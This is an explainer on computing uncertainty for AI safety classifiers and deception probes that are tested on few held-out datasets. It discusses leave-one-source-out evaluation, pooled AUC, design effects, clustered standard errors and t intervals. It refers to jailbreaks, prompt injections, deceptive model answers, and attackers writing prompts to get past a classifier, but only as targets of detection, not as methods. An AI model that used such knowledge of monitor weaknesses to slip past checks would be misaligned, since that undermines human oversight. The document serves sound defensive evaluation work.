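# Reporting uncertainty for safety classifiers tested on few held-out data sources

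## Safety classifiers, held-out sources and what the uncertainty is about

A safety classifier is a program that reads a text and decides whether to flag it as dangerous. Some classifiers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a language model's safety training. Others look for prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in an email, a web page or a tool's output for a model to follow), plain requests for harmful help, or deception in a model's own answers. Companies use these classifiers alongside a language model as an extra layer of defence. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) describes a broad agreement among AI laboratories and safety researchers that training the model to behave well is not enough by itself.

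Most classifiers take the text itself as input, while a probe uses the language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes the text. A linear probe is usually just a logistic regression on those numbers. Either kind of classifier gives each item (one labelled text or transcript) a score and flags the item if the score passes a threshold the operator has chosen.

Recall is the share of malicious items that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags. Both depend on the threshold. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a random malicious item scores higher than a random benign one, and it does not depend on the threshold. An AUC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Akinrele and Gowda emphasize false positives because most real prompts are benign and even a modest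 false positive rate can make a safeguard unusable.

Developers test safety classifiers on datasets, most of them public, and a test with a hundred thousand items may draw them from fewer than twenty datasets. A source is a dataset or other group of items with a common origin. Statisticians call it a cluster, and G is the number of sources in a test. A classifier's performance on data from a new source depends on how much its performance varies from source to source. A test gives only G readings of that variation, however many items each source contains.

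### Why the test sources have to be new

The usual way to test a classifier is to shuffle the items from all the datasets, train on most of them and test on the rest, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. Fomin (2026) explains in *When Benchmarks Lie* that a classifier may then learn that texts formatted like the Enron email archive are benign and texts formatted like WildJailbreak, a jailbreak collection, are malicious. It will do very well on the shuffled test without having learned anything about attacks in general. This shortcut is easiest to learn when a dataset contains only one class, because any feature that identifies the dataset then also identifies the label.

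A language model's raw activations contain the information needed for such a shortcut. Fomin trained a separate classifier on them to name the dataset an item came from, and it was right 89.1% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. That does not prove that the attack classifier uses the same information, and Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the whole loss of performance on new datasets. But a shuffled test cannot rule out a shortcut, and a test on an unfamiliar dataset can at least measure how much performance drops.

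Leave-one-source-out evaluation does this with whatever datasets a developer already has:

1. Set one of the G sources aside completely.
2. Train a fresh classifier on the other G − 1 sources.
3. Run it on the source that was set aside and compute the metric there. This is the source-level result.
4. Put the source back and repeat with the next, until each source has had its turn.

In symbols, if $D_i$ is source $i$ and $f_{-i}$ is the classifier trained on everything else, the evaluation yields

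$$r_i = \text{Metric}(f_{-i}, D_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, G.$$

Researchers on domain generalization (the study of how models carry over to new kinds of data) used this protocol before Fomin applied it to prompt-attack classifiers, one dataset at a time. It requires G rounds of training, which each take minutes for a logistic regression but could be impractical for a large fine-tuned model.

The alternative is to run one finished classifier on outside datasets. *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) did this with a prompt-injection classifier in which two language models argue for and against an input and a third gives the verdict. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) took eight probe designs from earlier work and tested them on answers that language models gave while playing 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. It also tested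 them on three further datasets in which truth conflicts with a concept that usually accompanies it. Each design failed on at least one of those three datasets.

Testing a finished classifier measures the program that will actually run, whereas leave-one-source-out evaluation tests G classifiers that nobody will deploy, since a developer would normally train the final version on all G sources. The average result of leave-one-source-out evaluation describes a training recipe with one source missing, and the G results are somewhat correlated because the classifiers share most of their training data. Its advantage is that every dataset in the collection yields a test result. Testing a finished classifier requires datasets that its developers never used, which is hard to guarantee with public data. Wu and Maslowski list fresh real-world attacks as a missing control against contamination, meaning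 test items that were already in a model's training data.

### Fomin's study and the six recalls

Fomin collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 items, 47% of them malicious. The datasets cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract a secret password, and ordinary benign text. Two of the password datasets, Gandalf and Mosscap, share a system prompt and a goal, so Fomin merged the smaller (114 items) into the larger, leaving 17 sources. Six of these are entirely malicious, five are entirely benign, and six are mixed.

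The main classifier is a linear probe on the raw last-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, at the last token of the user's message. Fomin repeated the comparison on three more language models. The first column of results comes from five-fold cross-validation, which shuffles the items, splits them into five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four.

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, datasets held out | Published gap, in points |
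|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The AUCs in the last row differ by 16.9 points, more than rounding can explain, so one of the printed figures is slightly wrong. The difference is in the same direction for all four models. Fomin chose the layer for the other three models by their accuracy on held-out datasets, which if anything inflates their held-out scores. Six of the datasets provide official test splits, but results on these predicted performance on held-out datasets no better than cross-validation did. The Llama probe reached an AUC of 0.997 on them.

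Eleven of the 17 sources contain only one class, and an AUC needs both, so Fomin pooled the held-out predictions from all rounds and computed a single AUC. That AUC compares scores from 17 different classifiers, and the scores are not quite on the same scale, since the best threshold for a single dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Fomin's 95% interval for the pooled AUC, 0.911 to 0.915, is also much too narrow to reflect the uncertainty about performance on other datasets.

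On safeguard, a mixed collection, accuracy fell from 97.9% on the official test split to 96.7% when the probe was trained without that dataset. On jayavibhav, another mixed collection, it fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. These gaps are approximate because the two accuracies for each dataset come from different sets of items. Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, including reweighting the training data and removing the directions in activation space that identify datasets. Their effect on overall held-out performance ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7 points.

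For working through the statistics, the six all-malicious datasets are the most convenient part of the study, because accuracy on them is simply recall. Fomin published these figures for the raw-activation probe on Llama-3.1-8B, at a threshold of 0.5:

| Held-out source | What it contains | Items | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | direct harmful requests | 520 | 90.8% |
| HarmBench | harmful requests, some with context | 400 | 42.8% |
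| InjecAgent | injections in tool outputs | 1,054 | 98.9% |
| LLMail | injections in emails | 9,998 | 71.4% |
| Mosscap | password extraction | 10,114 | 79.4% |
| Yanismiraoui | multilingual jailbreaks | 1,034 | 55.8% |

The unweighted average of the six recalls is 73.2%. Pooling all 23,120 items gives 75.4%, which mostly reflects LLMail and Mosscap because they supply 87% of the items. Neither number describes the recall to expect on a new dataset very well, since four of the six recalls are more than 17 points from the unweighted average.

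The type of attack explains little of the spread in recall. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, yet their recalls are 48 points apart. Recall also depends on the language model. The probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the InjecAgent items, while the Llama probe caught nearly all of them. So a developer who knows the recall on five of these datasets has little basis for predicting the recall on the sixth.

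### How few sources a test usually has

Six sources is not unusually few. Akinrele and Gowda tested their prompt-injection detectors on three outside collections, and Wu and Maslowski also used three. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) evaluates existing prompt-injection detectors on four datasets, each representing a different kind of departure from the training data. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested deception probes on ten datasets. At the upper end, *Beyond AUROC* (2026) covers twelve families of jailbreaks, though three of these are versions of one paraphrasing attack, each written by a different model. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested deception probes on, among other things, 14 scenarios in which an agent may pursue a hidden task.

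A metric can be measured on fewer sources than the evaluation has datasets. Of Wu and Maslowski's three datasets, LLMail-Inject contains only attacks, NotInject contains only benign prompts that use suspicious words, and the third, from the company Qualifire, contains both. Recall is therefore measured on LLMail-Inject and Qualifire, and the false positive rate on NotInject and Qualifire. Recall can differ between its two sources. When Wu and Maslowski asked the small model Phi-4-mini to judge inputs directly, it caught 17.4% of the attacks from LLMail-Inject and 48.1% of those from Qualifire. LLMail-Inject alone supplied 5,000 items, so chance in the choice of items cannot explain that difference.

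Natarajan and colleagues found a similar spread for deception. Their baseline probe, trained on simple factual statements under instructions to be honest or deceptive, had a mean AUC of 0.689 over the ten datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.165. Its AUC ranged from 0.984 on a game in which the model has to convince someone, down to 0.374 on questions that pressure the model to lie about facts it has learned. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the baseline probe missed much of the signal available within the datasets.

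Not every test shows such variation. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector of attempts to steal a model's hidden instructions, holding out each of four attack families in turn, and reports recalls of 100%, 99.9%, 100% and 100%. This is a good result for those four families but weaker evidence about a fifth. Even if one family in five defeated the detector, there would be a 41% chance (0.8 to the fourth power) that four families picked at random included none that did, and the results would look just like these.

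### Three targets

An interval around the 73.2% figure could reasonably be meant to contain any of at least three quantities, and each requires a different calculation.

A standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate over imagined repeats of the study. For a recall $p$ on $n$ independently drawn items, it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. HarmBench's recall of 42.8% on 400 items has a standard error of 2.5 points, and InjecAgent's recall has a standard error of 0.3 points. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a rule that should capture the true value in 95% of repeats. Coverage is the share of repeats in which it does. A rule with a nominal 95% can have a coverage of 70%, for instance because it overlooks something that would change from one repeat to the next.

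So everything turns on what would change in a repeat. Let $\theta_i$ be the true recall on source $i$, the figure one would get from an unlimited supply of items of that kind. Let the sources come from some larger population of sources, over which true recall has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$ (the between-source standard deviation). The target can then be any of these:

| Target | Quantity | What changes in a repeat | What narrows the interval |
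|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly these sources | the mean of $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_G$ | the items | more items |
| The average source | $\mu$ | the sources and the items | mainly more sources |
| The next source | $\theta_{G+1}$ | the sources, the items and the new source | more sources, down to a limit |

With $n$ items from each source, and $v$ for the average of $\theta_i(1-\theta_i)$, the average of the observed recalls misses these targets by an error whose variance is, respectively,

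$$\frac{v}{Gn}, \qquad \frac{\tau^2}{G} + \frac{v}{Gn}, \qquad \tau^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{G} + \frac{v}{Gn}.$$

The item term shrinks as datasets grow. The term $\tau^2/G$ shrinks only with more sources, and the separate $\tau^2$ in the last expression does not shrink with either. A developer who had tested on a thousand sources and knew $\mu$ almost perfectly would still face the full variation between sources when predicting the result on a new one.

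For these six sources alone, combining their standard errors gives a standard error of 0.5 points for average recall and a 95% interval of about 72.1% to 74.2%. This assumes that the items in each dataset are a random sample of what the dataset represents. The assumption fits Mosscap, where Fomin used about 10,000 of some 224,000 recorded attempts. It fits AdvBench less well, because the 520 items are the whole dataset and recall on it is known exactly. In either case, the interval excludes uncertainty about other sources, so it is not a range for average recall across sources in general, let alone for recall on the next source.

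Economists have argued over a close relative of this problem, namely whether a standard error should allow for people in the same state resembling each other. A common view is that one should allow for it whenever it makes a difference. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, disagree. They describe sampling in two stages, in which a researcher draws clusters from a population of clusters and then draws units within them. If the data contain only a small fraction of the clusters, the standard error has to reflect the luck of which clusters came up. If the data contain a random sample of units from every cluster that anyone cares about, a plain average needs no such adjustment, and making one gives an interval that is too wide, possibly by a lot. (Clustering matters for a further reason in experiments that assign treatments to whole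 clusters, which has no counterpart here.)

In the 2017 version of the paper, Abadie and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated population of ten million units in exactly 100 clusters. A treatment raises the outcome in half of the clusters and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, so the average effect is zero. They drew a random 1% of the units 10,000 times. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true average effect in 95.0% of the samples. Intervals adjusted for clustering contained it in 100.0%, because their standard errors were about seven times as large. If the 100 clusters had been drawn at random from 1,000, the adjusted intervals would have been the right ones. Abadie and colleagues write that "both standard errors are correct, but for different estimands", an estimand being the quantity one wants to estimate. One cannot tell from the sample which interval to use, because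 the sample looks the same whether or not there are other clusters that were not drawn.

For safety classifiers the choice is usually easy. AdvBench, HarmBench and the other four are a few sources from a large and growing population, so the uncertainty should account for which ones Fomin happened to include. The exception is when a team cares only about a fixed list of sources, for example because it has promised to keep recall above some level on six named test suites and wants to know whether a new version still does.

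A deployer, however, typically wants to know what will happen when people start using an attack that isn't in any of these datasets, which is a question about the next source. An interval for the average source can be quite narrow even when single sources land 30 points below the average, as HarmBench does here. The same holds for false positives, perhaps more obviously, because a company's own users are one source of benign text and the rate on that source is the only one the company will see. In Fomin's five benign datasets, the rate ran from 0.4% on Dolly, a set of instructions and questions, to 17.4% on the Enron emails, so the average of the five is a poor guide for a firm that wants to screen its email.

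Performance on the average source is the right target for someone comparing training recipes, or managing many deployments where good and bad results can offset each other. It would also suit a single deployer whose traffic mixes many sources in about the same proportions as the population, but attackers who find a method that works have every reason to keep using it, which could skew that mix.

Any statement about the next source needs an assumption that links it to the sources already tested, usually exchangeability. Sources are exchangeable if their order carries no information, so that someone given the recalls on the six tested sources and a seventh, in shuffled order, could not tell which came last. The seventh source is then as likely as any other to have the lowest recall. Exchangeability is plausible if the seventh source is another public benchmark of the same general sort. It is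 much less plausible if an attacker has studied the classifier and written prompts to get past it, and Fomin warns that leave-one-source-out results do not measure robustness to such attacks.

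## Why intervals computed over pooled items are too narrow

The quickest way to compute an interval for recall is to pool all 23,120 malicious items from the six sources and treat them as independent draws. The probe flags 75.4% of them, so the formula $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ gives a standard error of 0.28 percentage points and a 95% interval of 75.4% ± 0.6 points. None of the six source-level recalls falls inside this interval. The closest are Mosscap, 4 points above the pooled figure, and LLMail, 4 points below it. HarmBench is 33 points below.

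The pooled interval is about right for a repeat of the study that draws new items from the same six sources in the same proportions. It is far too narrow for recall on the average source, because the classifier's results on items from the same source are not independent. For example, the classifier will probably miss an item from HarmBench, whatever the pooled recall is.

### Splitting the variance

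Each observed recall is the true recall on that source plus the luck of which items the test happened to include. The two parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add. With $m$ items from each of $G$ sources, the average recall $\bar r$ therefore has variance

$$\text{Var}(\bar r) = \frac{\tau^2}{G} + \frac{v}{Gm}.$$

Here $\tau$ is again the between-source standard deviation, and $v$ is the average variance of a single item's outcome within a source. Testing ten times as many items from the same sources would divide the second term by ten and leave the first unchanged.

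The standard deviation of the six recalls is 21.2 points, so the variance of their unweighted average is about 75 squared points. Item sampling contributes 0.3 squared points, or 0.4%. Adding more items from these six sources would therefore reduce the variance by at most 0.4%.

### The design effect

Survey statisticians usually express the same result as a multiplier. Score each item 1 if the classifier flags it and 0 if it doesn't. If both the source and the item are random, the variance of one such score is $\sigma^2 = \tau^2 + v$, and the intraclass correlation is the between-source share of it, $\rho = \tau^2/\sigma^2$. Substituting $\tau^2 = \rho\sigma^2$ and $v = (1-\rho)\sigma^2$ gives

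$$\text{Var}(\bar r) = \frac{\sigma^2}{Gm}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The fraction in front is the variance that $Gm$ independent items would have, and the bracket is the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) applies this formula, from Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys, to the recall of text classifiers. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent items that would be equally informative.

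With $G = 6$ sources of $m = 1{,}000$ items each and $\rho = 0.1$, the design effect is $1 + 999 \times 0.1 = 100.9$, so the 6,000 items give about as much information as 60 independent ones. At a recall of 75%, the standard error rises from 0.6 to 5.6 percentage points. As $m$ grows, the effective sample size approaches but never exceeds $G/\rho$, which is 60 here.

| Sources | Items per source | Total items | Design effect | Effective items |
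|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 60 | 1.9 | 32 |
| 6 | 100 | 600 | 10.9 | 55 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 100.9 | 59 |
| 6 | 10,000 | 60,000 | 1,000.9 | 60 |
| 12 | 100 | 1,200 | 10.9 | 110 |

With six sources, going from 100 to 10,000 items per source adds 59,400 labelled items, but this increases the effective sample size by only five independent items. Adding six more sources with 100 items each increases it by 55.

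An intraclass correlation of 0.1 is large enough to matter. For a yes-or-no outcome, $\sigma^2$ equals $\mu(1-\mu)$, so if average recall is 75%, a correlation of 0.1 means that the standard deviation of true recall across sources is 14 points.

The design effect $D$ also determines how often an interval that ignores sources contains the true average. If the error in the average is roughly normal, a nominal 95% interval does so with probability $2\Phi(1.96/\sqrt{D}) - 1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability, called the coverage, is 15% for $D = 100.9$ but stays close to 95% when $D$ is close to 1. Anglin simulated a classifier that was right 90% of the time on average, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.1 between texts by the same person, and sampled about three texts per person. The design effect is then 1.2, and the formula predicts 93% coverage.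 In the simulation, a bootstrap interval (one built by resampling the data) that ignored who wrote which text had about 92% coverage.

Real sources differ in size, which increases the variance of a pooled figure. The pooled recall weights each source by its share of the items, $w_i$, so the between-source part of its variance is $\tau^2 \sum w_i^2$ instead of $\tau^2/G$. In the design effect, $m$ becomes $\sum m_i^2 / \sum m_i$, where $m_i$ is the size of source $i$. Anglin follows Kish in treating the plain average size as a reasonable approximation, but here the plain average is 3,853 items, less than half the correct figure of 8,861, because LLMail and Mosscap are so large.

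The six recalls give estimates of 21 points for $\tau$ and 0.159 for $v$, so $\rho \approx 0.22$. The design effect is then about 1,900, which makes the 23,120 items equivalent to 12 independent ones. The standard error of the pooled recall is 13 points, and the interval of ±0.6 points would contain the average source's recall less than 4% of the time. These figures are rough because six sources are too few to estimate $\rho$ precisely, and they assume that recall is unrelated to a source's size. But even a $\rho$ of 0.05 would leave only 52 effective items.

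With these weights, $\sum w_i^2$ is 0.38, the same as for 2.6 equally large sources, so pooling in effect loses more than half of the six sources. The unweighted average of 73.2% makes better use of them, but it measures something different. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) explains that pooled metrics describe performance on a random item, while equal-group averages describe performance on a random group. In its example, a classifier is right on 90% of a group of 10 and 80% of a group of 90, so its average accuracy is 85% by group and 81% by item. The two averages for the six attack datasets are only 2 points apart, but that is a coincidence that depends on the results for the two large sources.

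### The interval around Fomin's pooled AUC

The interval that Fomin prints for the pooled AUC, 0.911 to 0.915, has the same problem. It comes from DeLong's method, a standard formula for the variance of an AUC. For each malicious item, the method computes the share of benign items that it outscores, and for each benign item the share of malicious items that outscore it. If these shares have variances $S_1^2$ and $S_0^2$ over the $n_1$ malicious and $n_0$ benign items, then

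$$\text{Var}(\widehat{\text{AUC}}) = \frac{S_1^2}{n_1} + \frac{S_0^2}{n_0}.$$

Fomin's collection has about 49,000 malicious and 56,000 benign items, so both terms are tiny.

According to *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, the method requires a model that is already trained and fixed, and test cases drawn randomly and independently from the whole intended population. It then accounts for chance differences between test samples. So the range from 0.911 to 0.915 describes, at best, what Fomin would find by drawing another 105,000 items from the same 17 sources in the same proportions and scoring them with the same 17 classifiers. It is not a range for the AUC on an eighteenth source. Within-source AUC can be calculated for the six mixed datasets, and it ranges from 0.655 for BIPIA (instructions hidden in emails, code and tables) to 0.994 for safeguard.

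Medical statisticians have developed AUC intervals that allow for dependence between observations. *Evaluation of Risk Prediction with Hierarchical Data* (Bay, Glynn and colleagues, 2023) does this for data on eyes, grouped by person and then by family. A similar adjustment would widen Fomin's interval, but it would have to estimate the dependence from only 17 sources. It also would not settle whether the pooled AUC is worth estimating.

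### What a pooled AUC compares

Let $a_g$ be the share of all malicious items that come from source $g$, $b_h$ the share of all benign items that come from source $h$, and $A_{gh}$ the probability that a random malicious item from $g$ outscores a random benign item from $h$. Then

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_g \sum_h a_g\, b_h\, A_{gh}.$$

Only the terms with $g = h$ compare items from the same source. Based on the published sizes and class shares, those terms cover 2% of the 2.7 billion pairs in Fomin's collection. Another 34% pair an item from an all-malicious source with one from an all-benign source. The pooled AUC of 0.912 therefore almost entirely measures how the probe ranks items from different sources against each other.

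A pooled AUC can overstate how well a classifier detects malicious items. If every source contained a single class, a classifier that only identified the source could reach a pooled AUC of 1 without being able to tell a malicious email from a benign one. Leave-one-source-out evaluation makes this harder, but a held-out source can resemble a training source. Dolly and OpenOrca are both collections of ordinary instructions, so a probe that has learned to score one low will probably score the other low too.

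Pooling can also lower the AUC. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, construct a score that ranks every positive above every negative within each group, but shifts so much between groups that the ranking of items from different groups nearly always depends on which groups they belong to. With $K$ groups of equal size, each half positive, the pooled AUC is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac1{2K}$, or 0.53 for 17 groups.

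The construction is extreme, but milder versions occur in real data. Movahhedrad and colleagues reanalysed 35 scores meant to predict when a language model's answer is wrong, on four question-answering tasks. In 239 pairs of scores, one score had the higher AUC on every task. In 66 of these pairs, the other score had the higher pooled AUC for some mix of the four tasks. Many such reversals disappeared under a different rule for marking answers correct, so the count of 66 is not a reliable guide to how common they are.

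Fomin's pooled AUC of 0.912 combines scores from 17 classifiers. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) warns against pooling scores from different rounds of cross-validation, because each fitted model can add its own constant to the scores. Experiments with pooled estimates have found a strong downward bias. Such a bias would make 0.912 too low, while the classifiers' recognition of familiar kinds of source would make it too high. The published figures do not show which effect is larger.

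The alternative is to compute an AUC within each source and average the results. Fomin does this for a second probe, trained on features from a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as a large set of features, most of them inactive). The probe's mean AUC over the mixed datasets is 0.867 and its pooled AUC is 0.838, although the training settings differed slightly between the two figures.

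Which one a developer should want depends on the deployment. Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, argue that ranking within a cluster matters most when a model supports decisions within that cluster, such as whom to treat at one hospital. A firm that screens only its own email is in this position. An operator who applies one threshold to traffic from many sources needs scores to be comparable across them, so cross-source pairs are relevant. But the pairs should appear in the proportions of the operator's traffic, whereas Fomin's proportions mostly reflect a cap of about 10,000 items on most of the datasets.

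Averaging within sources has a price, which is that most sources drop out:

| Kind of source | Number in Fomin's study | Recall | False positive rate | AUC within the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All malicious | 6 | yes | no | no |
| All benign | 5 | no | yes | no |
| Mixed | 6 | yes | yes | yes |
| Sources that supply the metric | 17 | 12 | 11 | 6 |

So $G$ is 12 for recall, 11 for the false positive rate and 6 for AUC in a study of 17 sources. Accuracy can be computed for every source, but it equals recall on the all-malicious ones and one minus the false positive rate on the all-benign ones. Fomin's average accuracy over datasets, 80.6%, combines these values with six accuracies that depend on each mixed dataset's share of attacks. Adding three benign datasets would change this average even if the classifier were no better or worse.

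A mixed source can also have few items in one class. WildJailbreak has 2,210 items but only about 210 benign ones, so a false positive rate of 5% there would have an item-level standard error of 1.5 points. In such cases, item-level variance may be large enough to matter.

### Clustered standard errors

People who evaluate language models have known about the problem for some time, and there is a popular remedy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the clustered standard error from the social sciences whenever questions come in related groups. Let $\bar s$ be the mean score over all $n$ items, $d_{ic}$ the amount by which item $i$ of cluster $c$ scores above or below that mean, and $\text{SE}_{\text{item}}$ the ordinary standard error. Then

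$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \text{SE}_{\text{item}}^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_{i<j} d_{ic}\,d_{jc}.$$

The double sum takes in every pair of different items in the same cluster once. If items in a cluster tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. Apart from a negligible difference between $n$ and $n-1$, the expression simplifies to

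$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c n_c^2\,(\bar s_c - \bar s)^2},$$

with $n_c$ the size of cluster $c$ and $\bar s_c$ its mean. So anyone can compute it from a published table of source sizes and source-level results, with no need to estimate $\rho$ separately.

Miller reports the effect on three benchmarks, using results from Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM includes each of its 250 mathematics problems in ten languages.

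| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

Squaring the ratios gives design effects, which, together with the average cluster sizes, imply intraclass correlations of roughly 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3. The value of 0.22 for the six attack datasets falls within this range. But clusters in these benchmarks hold between 3 and 16 questions on average, while LLMail and Mosscap hold about 10,000 items each.

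Others have adopted the proposal. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents act illegally under EU law, applies it to 600 requests derived from 60 originals.

The formula assumes that clusters are independent draws and that there are enough of them for the central limit theorem to apply to clusters, since Miller's interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Miller states no minimum number of clusters. This hardly matters with 250 or more, but the formula is unreliable with very few. If there is only one cluster, $\bar s_c$ equals $\bar s$, so a classifier tested on 10,000 items from a single dataset gets a clustered standard error of exactly zero.

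A weaker version of this problem occurs with six sources. Applied to the attack datasets, the formula gives a standard error of 2.9 points and an interval from 69.7% to 81.1%. That interval is ten times as wide as the item-level one, but still much too narrow if recall really varies by 21 points between sources, which implies a standard error of 13 points. The formula gives a small standard error because LLMail and Mosscap largely determine the pooled mean, and their recalls happen to be only 8 points apart, so both are close to it. If LLMail had swapped sizes with HarmBench, and Mosscap with InjecAgent, the same six recalls would have given a clustered standard error of 17 points. Because the estimate depends so heavily on dataset sizes, it is not a usable measure of between-source uncertainty.

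Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object to Miller's approach more broadly in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They simulated small benchmarks with clustered questions and found that neither ordinary nor clustered intervals reached their nominal coverage. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster reached it. They also say they know of no readily available frequentist method for such data, which seems too pessimistic because fairly simple corrections for a small number of clusters exist. In Anglin's simulations with 20 people and about 30 texts each, an interval that used the effective sample size alone had 93.0% coverage. Replacing 1.96 with a larger multiplier, based on the number of people rather than the number of texts, raised coverage to 94.7%.

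## Standard errors and t intervals from source-level results

The larger multiplier in Anglin's simulation comes from the t distribution. The simplest valid interval for the average source also uses a t multiplier, and is calculated from a single number for each source, such as its recall, rather than from the individual items.

With source-level results $r_1, \dots, r_G$, compute their mean $\bar r$ and their standard deviation $s$:

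$$s^2 = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(r_i - \bar r)^2, \qquad \text{interval} = \bar r \pm t_{G-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{G}}.$$

The multiplier $t_{G-1}$ is the 97.5th percentile of the t distribution with $G-1$ degrees of freedom. Item-level noise needs no separate term because it already increases the spread of the $r_i$, which $s$ measures.

The multiplier is larger than 1.96 because $s$ is a rough estimate. If recall is normally distributed across sources, a standard deviation of 21.2 points estimated from six sources is compatible with a true value anywhere from 13 to about 50 points. The last column of the table shows the actual coverage of a nominal 95% interval that uses 1.96 instead, also assuming normally distributed results.

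| Sources | Multiplier | Half-width if $s$ = 21.2 points | Coverage with 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 190 | 70% |
| 3 | 4.30 | 53 | 81% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 26 | 88% |
| 6 | 2.57 | 22 | 89% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 15 | 92% |
| 20 | 2.09 | 10 | 94% |

For the six attack datasets, the standard error is $21.2/\sqrt6 = 8.6$ points, so the interval is 73.2% ± 22 points, or 51% to 95%. This is about 40 times as wide as the interval that treats all 23,120 items as independent. The same calculation works for any metric. For example, Natarajan and colleagues tested a baseline deception probe on ten datasets and found a mean AUC of 0.689 with a standard deviation of 0.165, which gives an interval from 0.57 to 0.81.

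### The log-odds scale

A t interval can include impossible values, such as a recall above 100% or a false positive rate below zero. On Fomin's five all-benign datasets, the false positive rates are 0.4%, 2.0%, 4.9%, 7.6% and 17.4%. Their mean is 6.5%, and the t interval runs from −1.9% to 14.8%.

The usual remedy is to compute the interval on the log-odds scale, where a proportion $p$ becomes

$$\ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

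On the log-odds scale, a proportion of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2, 99% becomes 4.6 and 99.9% becomes 6.9. The scale has no upper or lower limit, and it stretches the region near 100%, where small differences in recall are large differences in the number of missed attacks. Going from 98% to 99% halves the misses, and on this scale it is about as large a step as going from 50% to 67%. Computing the t interval for the $\ell_i$ and converting its ends back with $p = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$ gives an interval for the false positive rate of 0.6% to 19.5%.

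In log-odds, the six recalls are 2.29 (AdvBench), −0.29 (HarmBench), 4.50 (InjecAgent), 0.91 (LLMail), 1.35 (Mosscap) and 0.23 (Yanismiraoui). Their mean is 1.50 and their standard deviation is 1.72, which gives a 95% t interval from −0.31 to 3.30, or 42% to 96% when converted back to recall.

The centre of this interval converts to 82%, well above the average recall of 73.2%. If log-odds are distributed symmetrically over the population of sources, 82% estimates the median source's recall, and 42% to 96% is an interval for that median. The mean is lower because some sources have very low recall. The raw-scale interval is more suitable for estimating average recall, for instance to predict the total number of missed attacks over many sources.

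The log-odds interval is also more sensitive to results near 100%. InjecAgent contributes 61% of the sum of squared deviations on the log-odds scale, compared with 30% on the raw scale. If recall on InjecAgent had been 99.9% instead of 98.9%, the lower end of the log-odds interval would have dropped from 42% to 30%. The better result would have lowered it because the t interval is symmetric on the log-odds scale, so an outlier stretches it in both directions.

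At exactly 0% or 100% the log-odds are infinite. This does happen. Fomin also trained two other probes on Llama-3.1-8B, and both caught all 1,054 InjecAgent items, while the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none. A common fix is to add half an item to both counts. If the classifier flags $k$ of $n$ items, one uses

$$\ell = \ln\frac{k + \tfrac12}{n - k + \tfrac12}.$$

A perfect score on 1,054 items then counts as 99.95%, and a perfect score on 20 items as 97.6%. It seems reasonable for a perfect score on the smaller dataset to count for less, but adding exactly half an item is arbitrary, and the amount can affect the interval. For one of the two probes, a small neural network, the log-odds interval is 23% to 99.5%. Adding a tenth of an item instead moves the lower end to 17%, and adding a whole item moves it to 25%. The raw-scale interval for the same probe is 41% to 98% and doesn't depend on this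 choice.

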